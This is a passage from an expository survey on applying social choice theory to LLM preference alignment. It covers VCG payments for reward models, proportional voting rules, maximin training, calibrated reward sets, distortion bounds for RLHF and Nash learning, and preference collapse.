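*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes payments instead. In its setting, several groups, such as departments of a company, share the cost of one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and training maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. For example, a group whose rewards are all positive but not all equal can always gain by lowering its reported score for the response it likes least.

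Their solution extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, in which each group pays for the welfare that others lose because it takes part. Suppose the legal department values writing style X at 6 and Y at 2, while the sales department values X at 1 and Y at 4. X wins by 7 to 6. Sales pays nothing, because legal would have got X anyway, and has a net gain of 1. If sales claims to value Y at 6, Y wins by 8 to 7. Sales then gets a style it values at 4 but pays 4, the amount legal loses, so lying reduces its net gain from 1 to 0.

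To calculate exact payments, the developer has to train one additional model per group to find out what would have happened without that group. Reusing intermediate versions from the main training run takes less computation but weakens the guarantee. The mechanism also assumes that money and reward are interchangeable, which is more plausible for corporate customers than for the public. In simulations with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, groups benefited from overstating their size or playing down the other group's preferences, and the payments removed this benefit.

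### How likely manipulation is

These results show that people can benefit from manipulation, but not how often they try it, because Sun and colleagues simulated the lies and Wojtowicz and colleagues treated the recorded choices as honest.

A paid annotator often has little to gain from answering strategically, because each person supplies a small share of the data and may never use the finished model. Careless answers are probably a bigger problem than strategic ones. Strategic answers would also be hard to detect, because honest people are inconsistent. In the kidney data, respondents gave a different answer to 6.9% of repeated questions. Someone who exaggerated a preference by answering consistently would look like an unusually careful annotator.

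People affected by a system have stronger motives to answer strategically, and sometimes more influence. In the food donation system described earlier, each staff member has about 15% of the vote. An employee of a recipient organisation could overstate the importance of its features. However, the voters train their models before they know which donations will arrive, so they cannot easily target a particular rival. A human dispatcher also makes the final choice.

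Organised groups are a more serious concern. The Borda manipulation needs 48 people to act together, which is unlikely among strangers but easy for a campaign that tells its supporters to rank the balanced answer last. Open websites also attract automated answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues screened bots out of the Moral Machine data, though the bots' presence doesn't show that anyone was trying to change the result. Strategyproofness offers little protection against fake voters, because it only prevents voters from gaining by misreporting their own preferences. Under random dictatorship, for example, someone with a thousand fake accounts has a thousand chances of being drawn. The payments Sun and colleagues propose discourage groups from overstating their size, but only if the developer can collect the money.

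## Minorities and proportional influence

Under majority rule, a minority can lose every dispute even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose 100 people vote on how a chatbot should answer 100 political questions, each with two possible answers. If the same 51 people always vote together against the other 49, the chatbot will give the answer the 51 prefer every time.

The standard axioms permit this, and with two options they can even require it. By May's theorem, a two-option rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic, and that always picks one winner without using chance, must follow the majority. Pareto optimality applies only when everyone agrees, so it doesn't help the 49 either.

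Unlike these axioms, which apply to one decision at a time, *proportionality* applies to a series of decisions. If a share α of the voters agree with each other, they should get their way in about a share α of the disputes. This differs from both majority rule and protecting the worst-off. If 80 people disagree with 20 others on 100 equally important questions, the 20 get their way on about 20 questions under proportionality, none under majority rule, and 50 under a rule that protects the worst-off.

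| Principle | Disputes won by the 80 | Disputes won by the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100 | 0 |
| Proportionality | 80 | 20 |
| Maximin (make the worst-off person as well off as possible) | 50 | 50 |

All three principles treat voters equally in the sense of anonymity, since it doesn't matter who the 20 are.

Proportionality matters most when the same people keep losing. If a different 49 people out of 100 were outvoted on each question, the average person would win 51% of the time under majority rule, and nobody would have much reason to complain.

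### What averaging gives a minority

Averaging preference vectors looks like a compromise, because the minority's vector always shifts the result toward the minority's preferences. Feffer and colleagues calculated how much the minority gains from this if everyone reports honestly. As in their analysis of strategic reports, they assume each group has a single vector of length 1.

A vector θ ranks a above b if the difference a − b is on θ's side of the line through the origin perpendicular to θ. If two vectors are at an angle φ, their perpendicular lines cross at the same angle, and the vectors rank a and b in opposite orders when a − b falls in either of the two wedges of angle φ between the lines. If a − b is equally likely to point in any direction, the rankings differ with probability φ/180°.

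The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors, at some angle ψ from the majority's. It contradicts the majority on a share ψ/180° of all pairs, and the minority wins exactly those disputes. The minority's share of disputes is therefore ψ/φ. If the majority's vector is (1, 0) and the minority's is (cos φ, sin φ), the average is (1 − α + α cos φ, α sin φ), so

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

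With a 40% minority and φ = 90°, the average is (0.6, 0.4), so ψ = 33.7° and the minority wins 33.7/90, or 37%, of disputes.

| Angle between the groups (φ) | Averaged vector's angle from the majority (ψ), 40% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21° | 8.4° | 40% | 10% |
| 90° | 33.7° | 37% | 7% |
| 120° | 40.9° | 34% | 5% |
| 170° | 18.6° | 11% | 1% |

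The minority gets nearly its fair share when the groups almost agree, very little when they are almost opposed, and nothing when they are exactly opposed (180°). At 170°, the two vectors nearly cancel, leaving 0.21 in the majority's direction and only 0.07 at right angles to it.

The first row uses the average angle between the earlier Moral Machine vectors, so averaging may have been close to proportional for those voters. But the calculation depends on the vectors having equal length. In an earlier example, 40 voters with longer vectors outweighed 60 with shorter ones.

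*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) similarly criticizes pooled reward models. It argues that the disadvantage arises when developers construct the training objective, and that corrections after deployment address only its effects.

Random dictatorship is exactly proportional on average, because the person drawn has a 40% chance of coming from a 40% minority. But if the system draws one person and follows them forever, one group wins every decision. A new draw for each decision spreads the wins more evenly. Feffer and colleagues report older objections that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

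### Keeping count across decisions

A system can also share out decisions without chance, by tracking which voters have already got their way. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules of this kind. In each round, every voter approves one or more options, and the rule picks one option.

Suppose that in each of five rounds, three of five voters approve option A and the other two approve option B. Three voting rules each choose A in three rounds and B in two, but they use different methods.

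- *Sequential Phragmén* treats each decision as a load of 1, which it divides among voters who approve the chosen option. It picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load lowest. In round one, A would leave its supporters with 1/3 each and B with 1/2, so A wins. In round two, A would raise its supporters' load to 2/3, so B wins. A wins round three, and the two options split the last two rounds.
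- The *Method of Equal Shares* gives each voter a budget of 1. With five voters and five rounds, each decision costs 1, and the rule picks the option whose supporters can pay for it most cheaply per person. A wins the first three rounds at 1/3 each. Its supporters are then out of money, so B wins the last two.
- *Proportional Approval Voting* considers all the rounds together. A voter who gets their way U times contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/U points, and the rule maximises the total. A 3–2 split gives 8.5 points, compared with 8.25 for 4–1 and 6.85 for 5–0.

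Real voters don't divide so neatly, so Chandak and colleagues use axioms that cover any group of voters who agree in some of the rounds. Suppose that in each of k rounds there is an option that every member of a group approves, and that the group has at least ℓ · n/k members, where n is the total number of voters. *Proportional justified representation* (PJR) requires that at least ℓ decisions are each approved by at least one member of the group. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) requires that a single member approves at least ℓ decisions. For example, 49 of 100 voters who agree in all of 100 rounds are entitled to 49 decisions, and if they agree in only 50 of those rounds, they are entitled to 24. The weak version of each axiom covers only groups that agree in every round.

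| Rule | What it must know in advance | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | Number of rounds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Proportional Approval Voting | All options and votes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sequential Phragmén is the most practical of the three for a chatbot or a food bank, whose future decisions can't be known in advance. It guarantees PJR after every round, but a rule can satisfy PJR by pleasing different members of a group at different times. Chandak and colleagues give an example with ten voters and ten rounds, in which six voters all approve option c in every round. Sequential Phragmén alternates between a and b, and each of the six approves only five decisions, although EJR entitles at least one of them to six.

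They tested the rules on Moral Machine data by fitting one Plackett–Luce model to each of 197 countries and letting the countries vote on 100 dilemmas with 100 options each. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country. This combined model chose the most approved option in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally than the combined model did, despite its balanced training data, and left the countries in the bottom quarter better off.

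The difference appeared because Chandak and colleagues deliberately generated dilemmas that divided the countries. With randomly chosen dilemmas, the countries' preferences were very similar. Two of the five rules the researchers counted as proportional also lack the guarantees in the table.

Data from US elections give some idea of how much proportionality reduces average satisfaction. When the offices and ballot measures in each district were treated as a series of decisions, Proportional Approval Voting distributed satisfaction more equally than picking the most popular option each time, and average satisfaction was almost as high.

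Chandak and colleagues also note that no proportional rule in their setting is strategyproof. Under Sequential Phragmén, for example, voters can benefit from hiding their support for an option that will win anyway, because they then carry none of its load. Random dictatorship avoids this problem only because it picks the deciding voter at random.

### Proportional answers to a single prompt

A language model can also share influence within a single prompt, by giving each response a probability that reflects its support. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, call this *population-proportional alignment*. Write w(a) for the share of people whose favourite response is a. A policy π satisfies the axiom at strength α (no longer the minority's share) if

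π(a) / w(a) ≥ α for every response a that is somebody's favourite

Random dictatorship achieves α = 1. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, RLHF and Nash learning can't guarantee any positive α, because in a 51–49 split between two responses, both methods give all the probability to the majority's favourite.

However, developers usually have pairwise comparisons, which don't show how many people like each response best. In the first section's evenly divided population, 50 people rank A≻B≻C and 50 rank C≻B≻A, so every pair splits 50–50 and B is nobody's favourite. If 50 people instead ranked B≻A≻C and 50 ranked C≻A≻B, every pair would still split 50–50, but half the population would like B best and nobody would like A best.

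Comparisons do set an upper limit on each group's size. Anyone whose favourite is a prefers it to every rival, so w(a) can't exceed the share of people who prefer a to its strongest rival:

u(a) = min over b of P(a≻b)

Kim and colleagues give each response a probability of u(a) divided by the sum of all the u values. In the earlier profile, where 40 people rank A≻B≻C, 35 rank B≻C≻A and 25 rank C≻A≻B, the limits u(A), u(B) and u(C) are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Because they add up to 1, they must equal the true shares, so the policy is exactly proportional.

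In the example where every pair splits 50–50, all three limits are 0.5, and each response gets a third of the probability. The two real groups each get 33% instead of 50%, which makes α two thirds. Kim and colleagues prove that with m responses, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee an α above 2/m, so two thirds is the most that any such method could guarantee here. With ten responses, the guarantee is at most 20% of a group's fair share.

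Near-copies are a problem for this method too. In the original chatbot example, 51 people rank A≻B≻C, 49 rank B≻C≻A, and the method gives B 49%. If we add a second wording of A, and everyone ranks the two wordings next to each other but people split evenly over which is better, the limits become 0.50 for each wording and 0.49 for B, so B's probability falls to 33%.

A second axiom, *population-bounded manipulability*, limits how far a group can raise the probability of its favourite by misreporting. Under this method, a group with a share w of the population can raise it to at most (1 + w)/2. This bound still allows a 20% group to raise the probability to 60% in the worst case, so the guarantee is much weaker than strategyproofness.

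Proportionality also conflicts with Condorcet consistency, which would give A 100% in the chatbot example. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting β and make each probability proportional to u(a) · e^(β · u(a)). In the example, A gets 51% with β = 0, 56% with β = 10 and 88% with β = 100.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method with β = 0 had an α of 0.49, while RLHF and Nash learning both scored zero. But people preferred its recommendations to random ones only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. Some loss is unavoidable, because a proportional policy has to recommend films that most people don't want.

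The results for language models are weaker. In a test with simulated opinions about colours, a proportionally trained model had an α of 0.09, so at least one colour got less than a tenth of the probability its supporters were due. On a dataset of general instructions, the results of proportional training differed little from those of a standard method that trains directly on comparisons. Kim and colleagues partly blame the AI classifier they used to measure which group each response served.

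Proportional sharing is also different from compromise. The axiom counts only first choices, so when 50 people rank A≻B≻C and 50 rank C≻B≻A, an exactly proportional policy gives A half the time and C half the time, and never gives B, the balanced answer.

### Several reward models instead of one

Developers could instead keep a small set of reward models whose rankings differ as much as people's do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses a and b, the weighted share of reward models that rank a above b equals P(a≻b). Two reward models are enough for the chatbot example. One ranks A≻B≻C and has a weight of 51%, and the other ranks B≻C≻A and has a weight of 49%.

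Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. This is because if we pick k people at random and use their true reward functions, the expected squared error of their vote share on any pair is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points, however large the population.

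In practice, nobody knows these reward functions. Halpern and colleagues train the models one after another, fitting each new one to the disagreement the earlier ones fail to explain. This requires several people's answers to each comparison, but not a record of who gave which answer. On four public datasets, groups of two to four models matched the recorded vote shares better than any single ranking could. The improvement levelled off at around six models. One of the datasets used scores from AI models instead of human answers.

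A developer can use the set to show users a range of answers, merge the answers into one, let users choose a model that suits them, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

Picking a reward model at random is not necessarily proportional, because calibration covers only pairs. Suppose half the voters rank A≻B≻C and half rank C≻B≻A, so every pair splits 50–50. An even mix of reward models that rank B≻A≻C and C≻A≻B would be perfectly calibrated, but the system would answer B half the time although no voter ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say developers would need richer data, such as people's favourites from longer lists.

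### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) aims to protect minorities of any size. The method fits a reward model to each group and trains the policy to maximise the lowest average reward among the groups, with the usual penalty for moving away from the initial model. If the groups are unknown, the method starts with several reward models, then alternates between assigning each annotator to the model that best predicts their answers and refitting the models.

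Unlike proportional sharing, maximin can produce compromises. Suppose the majority values options A, B and C at 1, 0.7 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 0.7 and 1. Maximin chooses B, which gives both groups 0.7, whether the minority is 40% of the population or 1%.

The result depends on comparing rewards between groups, but a common scale can't be inferred from their choices. If we added 1 to all the minority's rewards, its predicted choices would stay the same, but the majority would never be better off than the minority, so maximin would choose A. Developers therefore have to decide where each group's scale starts.

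Chakraborty and colleagues first tested a single reward model on two groups of annotators simulated with GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the minority group's choices 70% of the time. When the majority was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The model's accuracy for the majority was then 72%.

They then compared trained language models with the starting model, again using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model in one of three tests.

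| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Maximin did better for both groups, but its reward models seem to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the second row is the fairer comparison. The test also had only 50 prompts, and the simulated groups were so distinct that the method sorted every user correctly.

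Later work found that maximin works poorly when the worst-off group is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the results approached parity. With less data, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate to protect it. The bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's data, so the bound is about twice as large for a group with a quarter as many comparisons.

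Mukherjee and colleagues respond by learning shared traits from everyone's data and using each group's own answers only to weight those traits. This raised win rates by up to 20% over the original method. Their approach should help most when groups have a lot in common. A minority that cares about something nobody else does would still depend on its own few answers.

### Objections to sharing influence

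Proportional methods also give weight to harmful views. If 5% of people want a chatbot to insult a religious group, an exactly proportional policy will do so in about one answer in 20, whereas majority rule never would. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on sensitive issues. A developer can also remove unacceptable responses before applying a proportional method to the rest, but somebody has to decide which responses are unacceptable.

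Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove extreme reward models without losing much calibration. They define extreme by how often a model disagrees with the population, so developers would remove a model with harmless but unusual tastes and keep one with a harmful view that 40% of people hold. The guarantee is also weak when people are divided. On one of their datasets, the average majority was 63%, so even the best single model disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. The theorem covers only models that disagree more than twice that often, or over 74% of the time.

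Proportional influence makes little sense for questions of fact. If 51% of people are right about whether a medicine is safe and 49% are wrong, a chatbot that answers in proportion to their views gives the wrong answer 49% of the time.

Defining the groups is another problem, especially for maximin, since a developer who recognises one more small group can change the policy for everyone. Sorting annotators automatically still requires choosing how many groups to look for. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that the same person's preferences vary with context. The axioms for sequences of decisions avoid this difficulty because they cover every set of voters who agree, so nobody has to define the groups.

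Finally, some choices can't be split, and giving a minority its share of future decisions doesn't make up for losing the one that matters most. Sequential Phragmén assigns the same load to a trivial decision as to a major one. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance as an extension.

Decisions can also depend on each other. A city that lets one group choose where to build a school and another choose the bus routes may end up with a school that no bus reaches. Chandak and colleagues note that voters can adjust their later votes if the rule makes decisions one at a time. A preference model trained on isolated comparisons would not adjust this way unless its inputs included the earlier decisions.

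## Strength of preference and lost welfare

Sequential Phragmén treats trivial and major decisions alike, and most voting rules have a similar limitation. A ranking shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Economists call the order of someone's preferences *ordinal* information and their strength *cardinal* information. A method that uses only ordinal information can fail to choose the option that would benefit people most.

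### Two populations with the same rankings

In the chatbot example, response A takes a side, B is balanced and C declines to answer. Of 100 people, 51 rank them A≻B≻C and 49 rank them B≻C≻A. Here are two sets of utilities that fit those rankings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easygoing majority** | | | |
| Each of the 51 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of the 49 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 51.0 | 94.9 | 24.5 |
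| **Easygoing minority** | | | |
| Each of the 51 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each of the 49 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Total | 99.0 | 54.1 | 48.5 |

With an easygoing majority, the 51 who prefer A like B almost as much, so B has the highest total welfare. With an easygoing minority, the 49 who prefer B barely care which response they get, so A has the highest total. Both populations have the same rankings, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat them alike. If it picks a single response, it loses at least 45% of the achievable total in one of them.

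These totals make sense only if different people's utilities share a scale. Gambles can give one person's utilities a meaning. Someone with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C would be as happy with B for certain as with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. But no gamble shows whether one person's 0.9 represents as much welfare as another's.

A common fix is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. This assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. Rescaling would multiply the easygoing minority's small differences by 50, and A's total would fall from 99 to 51, behind B's 54.1. On this scale A always totals 51 and B at least 49, so B wins unless the 51 majority voters value it at less than about 0.04. Rescaling gives everyone a similar say, which some people may consider fair, but it discards how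 little the 49 care.

### Harsanyi's case for adding utilities

Even with a common scale, adding utilities needs a justification, since we could, for example, look only at the worst-off person instead. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding them. Suppose each person chooses between lotteries by expected utility, and so does whoever decides for the group. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

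The indifference condition means that the group's utility depends only on the list of members' expected utilities. If we toss a fair coin to choose between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of its values for the two, and so is the group's. Only a linear function preserves every such average. If the group must also prefer whatever some members prefer and none oppose, we can take all the function's weights to be positive.

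Harsanyi's theorem supports using a weighted sum of people's utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying the easygoing minority's utilities by 50 has the same effect on the comparison as giving each of those people 50 times the weight.

Critics also dispute the premises. Amartya Sen objected that utilities inferred from gambles may measure attitudes to risk rather than wellbeing. The economist Peter Diamond objected to requiring the group's preferences to follow expected utility theory. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, the equally weighted sum of their utilities is the same whether the first person gets it outright or a coin toss decides, but most people would consider the coin toss fairer.

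### Measuring the loss

If the goal is a high total, we can ask how much of it a method loses by seeing only comparisons. Write W(a) for the average utility of response a, and W(f) for the average utility of whatever method f chooses after unlimited comparisons. The method's *distortion* is

dist(f) = max over populations of [max over a of W(a)] / W(f)

A method's distortion is the largest ratio, across all populations, of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves (strictly, the least upper bound). A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that it achieves only half of that average in the worst population.

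In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) review earlier work showing that the distortion of every non-random rule that uses only rankings grows at least as fast as the square of the number of alternatives, even when utilities are normalised. Plurality achieves the best possible rate, while Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. They consider this a weakness of the classical framework, since few voting theorists recommend plurality.

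### What inconsistent answers reveal

Gölz and colleagues obtain much better guarantees by assuming that people answer inconsistently. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, without having to span the whole range, and the person chooses a over b with the Bradley–Terry probability

σ(η(u(a) − u(b)))

where σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^(−t)), as before, and η is the same for everyone. If people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, η is about 4.6.

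The two populations then answer differently. In the one with the easygoing majority, the 51 choose A over B only 61% of the time, while the 49 almost always choose B, so A wins 32% of comparisons with B. In the one with the easygoing minority, A wins 74%. If all pairs are equally common, a pooled reward model and Nash learning both pick the response with the highest total in each population. As η grows, people choose more consistently and the win rates depend less on strength of preference, until in the limit A beats B by 51 to 49 in both populations.

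The argument here depends heavily on the assumption of a common η, because choices alone can't distinguish weak preferences from careless answers, as with the length of θ earlier.

Without a penalty for leaving the base model, the distortion of Nash learning, which then returns a maximal lottery, is exactly

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η, this is about η/2. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee less. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove a lower bound that approaches η and an upper bound of D², which is of order η².

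| η | How often people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.1 to 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 to 25 |

### Where the loss comes from

Because the choice formula is curved, weak preferences influence the comparisons more, per unit of utility, than strong ones do. For tiny differences in utility, the probability that a person chooses the option they prefer rises above 50% at a rate of η/4 per unit of utility. Averaged over a full difference of 1, the rate is σ(η) − ½. With η = 4.6, the rates are 1.15 and 0.49, and the first divided by the second is D.

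Suppose 2.3% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The small group chooses a over any other response 99% of the time, and everyone else chooses the other response 51.1% of the time, so every pair splits 50–50 overall. The average utility of a is 2.34 times that of any other response, but if each person makes only one comparison, the data do not distinguish a from the rest.

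Nash learning never does worse than this, because for any two policies

P(π≻π′) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · W(π) − (σ(η) − ½) · W(π′)

The Nash policy π wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy, including the policy π′ with the highest welfare. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero, so W(π′) is at most D times W(π).

RLHF scores each response against all the others rather than directly against the best policy, so the factor D can enter twice. This scoring goes wrong in the following population, again with η = 4.6.

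| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.9% | 0 | 0 | just over 0.01 |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

Suppose almost every comparison includes response b. Response a ties with b, and c beats b very narrowly, so the reward model ranks c first even though a is worth three times as much on average. Nash learning never chooses c, because a beats c head-to-head with 50.8% of the vote.

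### Staying close to the base model

When training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, Gölz and colleagues compare each trained policy with the best policy that is no further from that model. Nash learning's distortion guarantee remains D for every base model and penalty strength, but with the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

The problem arises when the responses in the comparison data differ from those the base model writes. Suppose 3.5% of people value b at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. Almost every comparison includes c. Because b beats c 4.4% of the time and a beats c 4.3% of the time, b gets the higher reward. If the base model almost never writes c, and the penalty prevents training from changing that, the choice is between a and b. RLHF picks b, which has an average utility of 0.035,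 over a, which has 0.21. Average utility is therefore about six times lower than it would be with a, and the gap is more than 600-fold in a version of the example with η = 10.

If developers don't draw the two members of each pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit for a given η. Leaderboards such as Arena, which show new and highly ranked models more often, don't draw the two members independently.

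Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the base model, not to disagreement itself. For RLHF with clipped rewards, distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to η · B, where B bounds the absolute log ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the base model. Without a mismatch, this form of RLHF comes within a constant factor of the optimum. Collecting comparisons on the model's own responses therefore seems at least as important as replacing RLHF with Nash learning.

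### Asking for more information

Developers can also collect better data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that average rewards cannot, in general, be learned from one anonymous comparison per person. Procaccia and colleagues add that for any RLHF method, there is a population whose average rewards are arbitrarily far from the learned ones. The bounds on distortion still hold because they assume utilities between 0 and 1.

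*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result under stronger assumptions. It assumes that each person's utility is linear in a response's features, every θ has length 1, people always choose the response they prefer, and developers can find a pair of responses whose features differ in any given direction. One comparison per person is then enough to maximise average welfare. If the directions are chosen at random, the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses average to a multiple of the person's θ, because the components at right angles to θ cancel. Averaging over many people gives a multiple of the average θ, which determines how all responses rank by average utility.

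This is consistent with the lower bound of D, because fixing the length of θ rules out populations in which a few people care intensely and everybody else barely cares. Fixing the length is also an assumption about how to compare people, and the data cannot confirm it.

Even under these conditions, one comparison per person does not reveal how unequal the outcome is. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but anyone who cares about equality would choose the first. Telling such responses apart requires distinguishing indifference from polarisation.

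Suppose half of one population wants more detail, the other half wants less, and nobody cares about warmth. In a second population, people are divided in the same way about warmth, and nobody cares about detail. If indifferent people choose at random, any one question splits 50–50 in both populations. Asking each person two questions can distinguish them. Both questions offer a response with much more detail, but the first response is slightly warmer and the second slightly less warm. Everyone in the first population accepts both offers or rejects both, while everyone in the second accepts exactly one.

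Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of θ, given enough people. They extend the result to answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A developer could then choose the response with the highest average utility after subtracting a penalty for how much its utility varies between people. One comparison per person would also be enough if people said whether their preference was strong and "strong" meant the same gap in utility to everyone. Preference datasets often omit the annotators' identities, so recording which answers came from the same person could help a great deal.

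Asking people to choose the best of three responses helps in a different way. In an earlier example, people split 50–50 on every pair, whether B was nobody's favourite or the favourite of half the population. A best-of-three question would distinguish these two populations. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that such questions can reveal how people's rewards for different responses are correlated, which pairwise comparisons cannot do.

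Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which may indicate how strong a preference is because people tend to hesitate over close calls. But long responses also take longer to read, and some people read slowly, so a developer would have to separate these effects from hesitation.

### Welfare ratios or axioms

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) treats axioms as one of several ways to evaluate RLHF and distortion as a key alternative. An axiom can show that a method can fail, but not how much welfare is lost when it does. In the example of the easygoing majority, choosing B violates majority consistency but nearly doubles total welfare. Developers can also use distortion to compare methods when every method violates some attractive axiom.

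The two standards can conflict. Suppose that in the population where 2.3% of people love response a, the others like its rivals very slightly more than before. Then a loses every head-to-head contest but still has by far the highest average utility. With several comparisons per person, a method might detect the small group because its members repeatedly choose a. But Gölz and colleagues prove that, even then, a rule's worst-case distortion is at least D if it gives any response that loses every contest at most a 1/m chance of being chosen, where m is the number of responses. Many voting theorists would insist on the 1/m limit, though someone who accepts Harsanyi's argument and the common scale would reject it.

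The ratio can also be large when the loss is small. In the same population before the change, a has an average utility of 0.023 and its rivals 0.010, so the loss is about one hundredth of the scale. Adding 0.5 to every utility would change nobody's choices, but it would reduce the ratio from 2.34 to 1.03. As with maximin, a developer who relies on distortion has to assume a zero point and a common scale, neither of which is needed for axioms about rankings.

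Real populations may also be much easier than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people as utilities and trained policies on one simulated comparison per person. The comparisons followed the ratings exactly, so the theoretical bound was infinite. They measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.08 for a method that can give different groups different policies.

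Choosing coffees at random scored 1.12 by the same measure. Nash learning raised the population's average welfare but lowered the average in several groups. A guarantee about the population's average does not prevent such losses. The test was also fairly easy, because there were only four options and the policies had to stay close to random choice.

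## From a collective ranking to the behaviour of an AI system

Most of the axioms in earlier sections apply to a ranking of responses, or to the rewards behind it. Users interact with the policy that training derives from the ranking, not with the ranking itself, and the policy can violate an axiom that the ranking satisfies.

With the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, the ideal result of RLHF is

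π(a) ∝ μ(a) · e^(λ · r(a))

Each response's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

In the chatbot example, A is the partisan answer, B is the balanced answer and C is the refusal. Of the 100 people, 51 rank A≻B≻C and 49 rank B≻C≻A, and the pooled reward model gives A a reward of 0, B 0.71 and C −0.80. Suppose that the chatbot refuses 80% of the time before preference training.

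| | A (takes a side) | B (balanced) | C (declines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| λ = 1 | 25% | 17% | 59% |
| λ = 3 | 23% | 65% | 11% |
| λ = 10 | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |

All 100 people prefer B to C, and B gets a higher reward than C. Yet at λ = 1 the chatbot declines (C) more than three times as often as it gives the balanced answer (B). Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda ranking determines only the order of the factors by which training multiplies the original probabilities. Here B's probability more than triples and C's falls by a quarter, but C was so much more likely before training that it remains the most common response.

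Pushing harder fixes this at a price. At λ = 10, the chatbot almost never gives A, although 51 people like it best.

### Preference collapse

Suppose 55% of people prefer one response to another. A Bradley–Terry model that fits this split gives the preferred response a reward 0.2 higher. If the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the trained policy depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Majority's response | Minority's response |
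|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers typically use penalties that correspond to λ between 10 and 100. For two responses, such a penalty raises the population's preference odds to the power λ. With an 80–20 split and λ = 10, the majority's response becomes about a million times as likely as the minority's.

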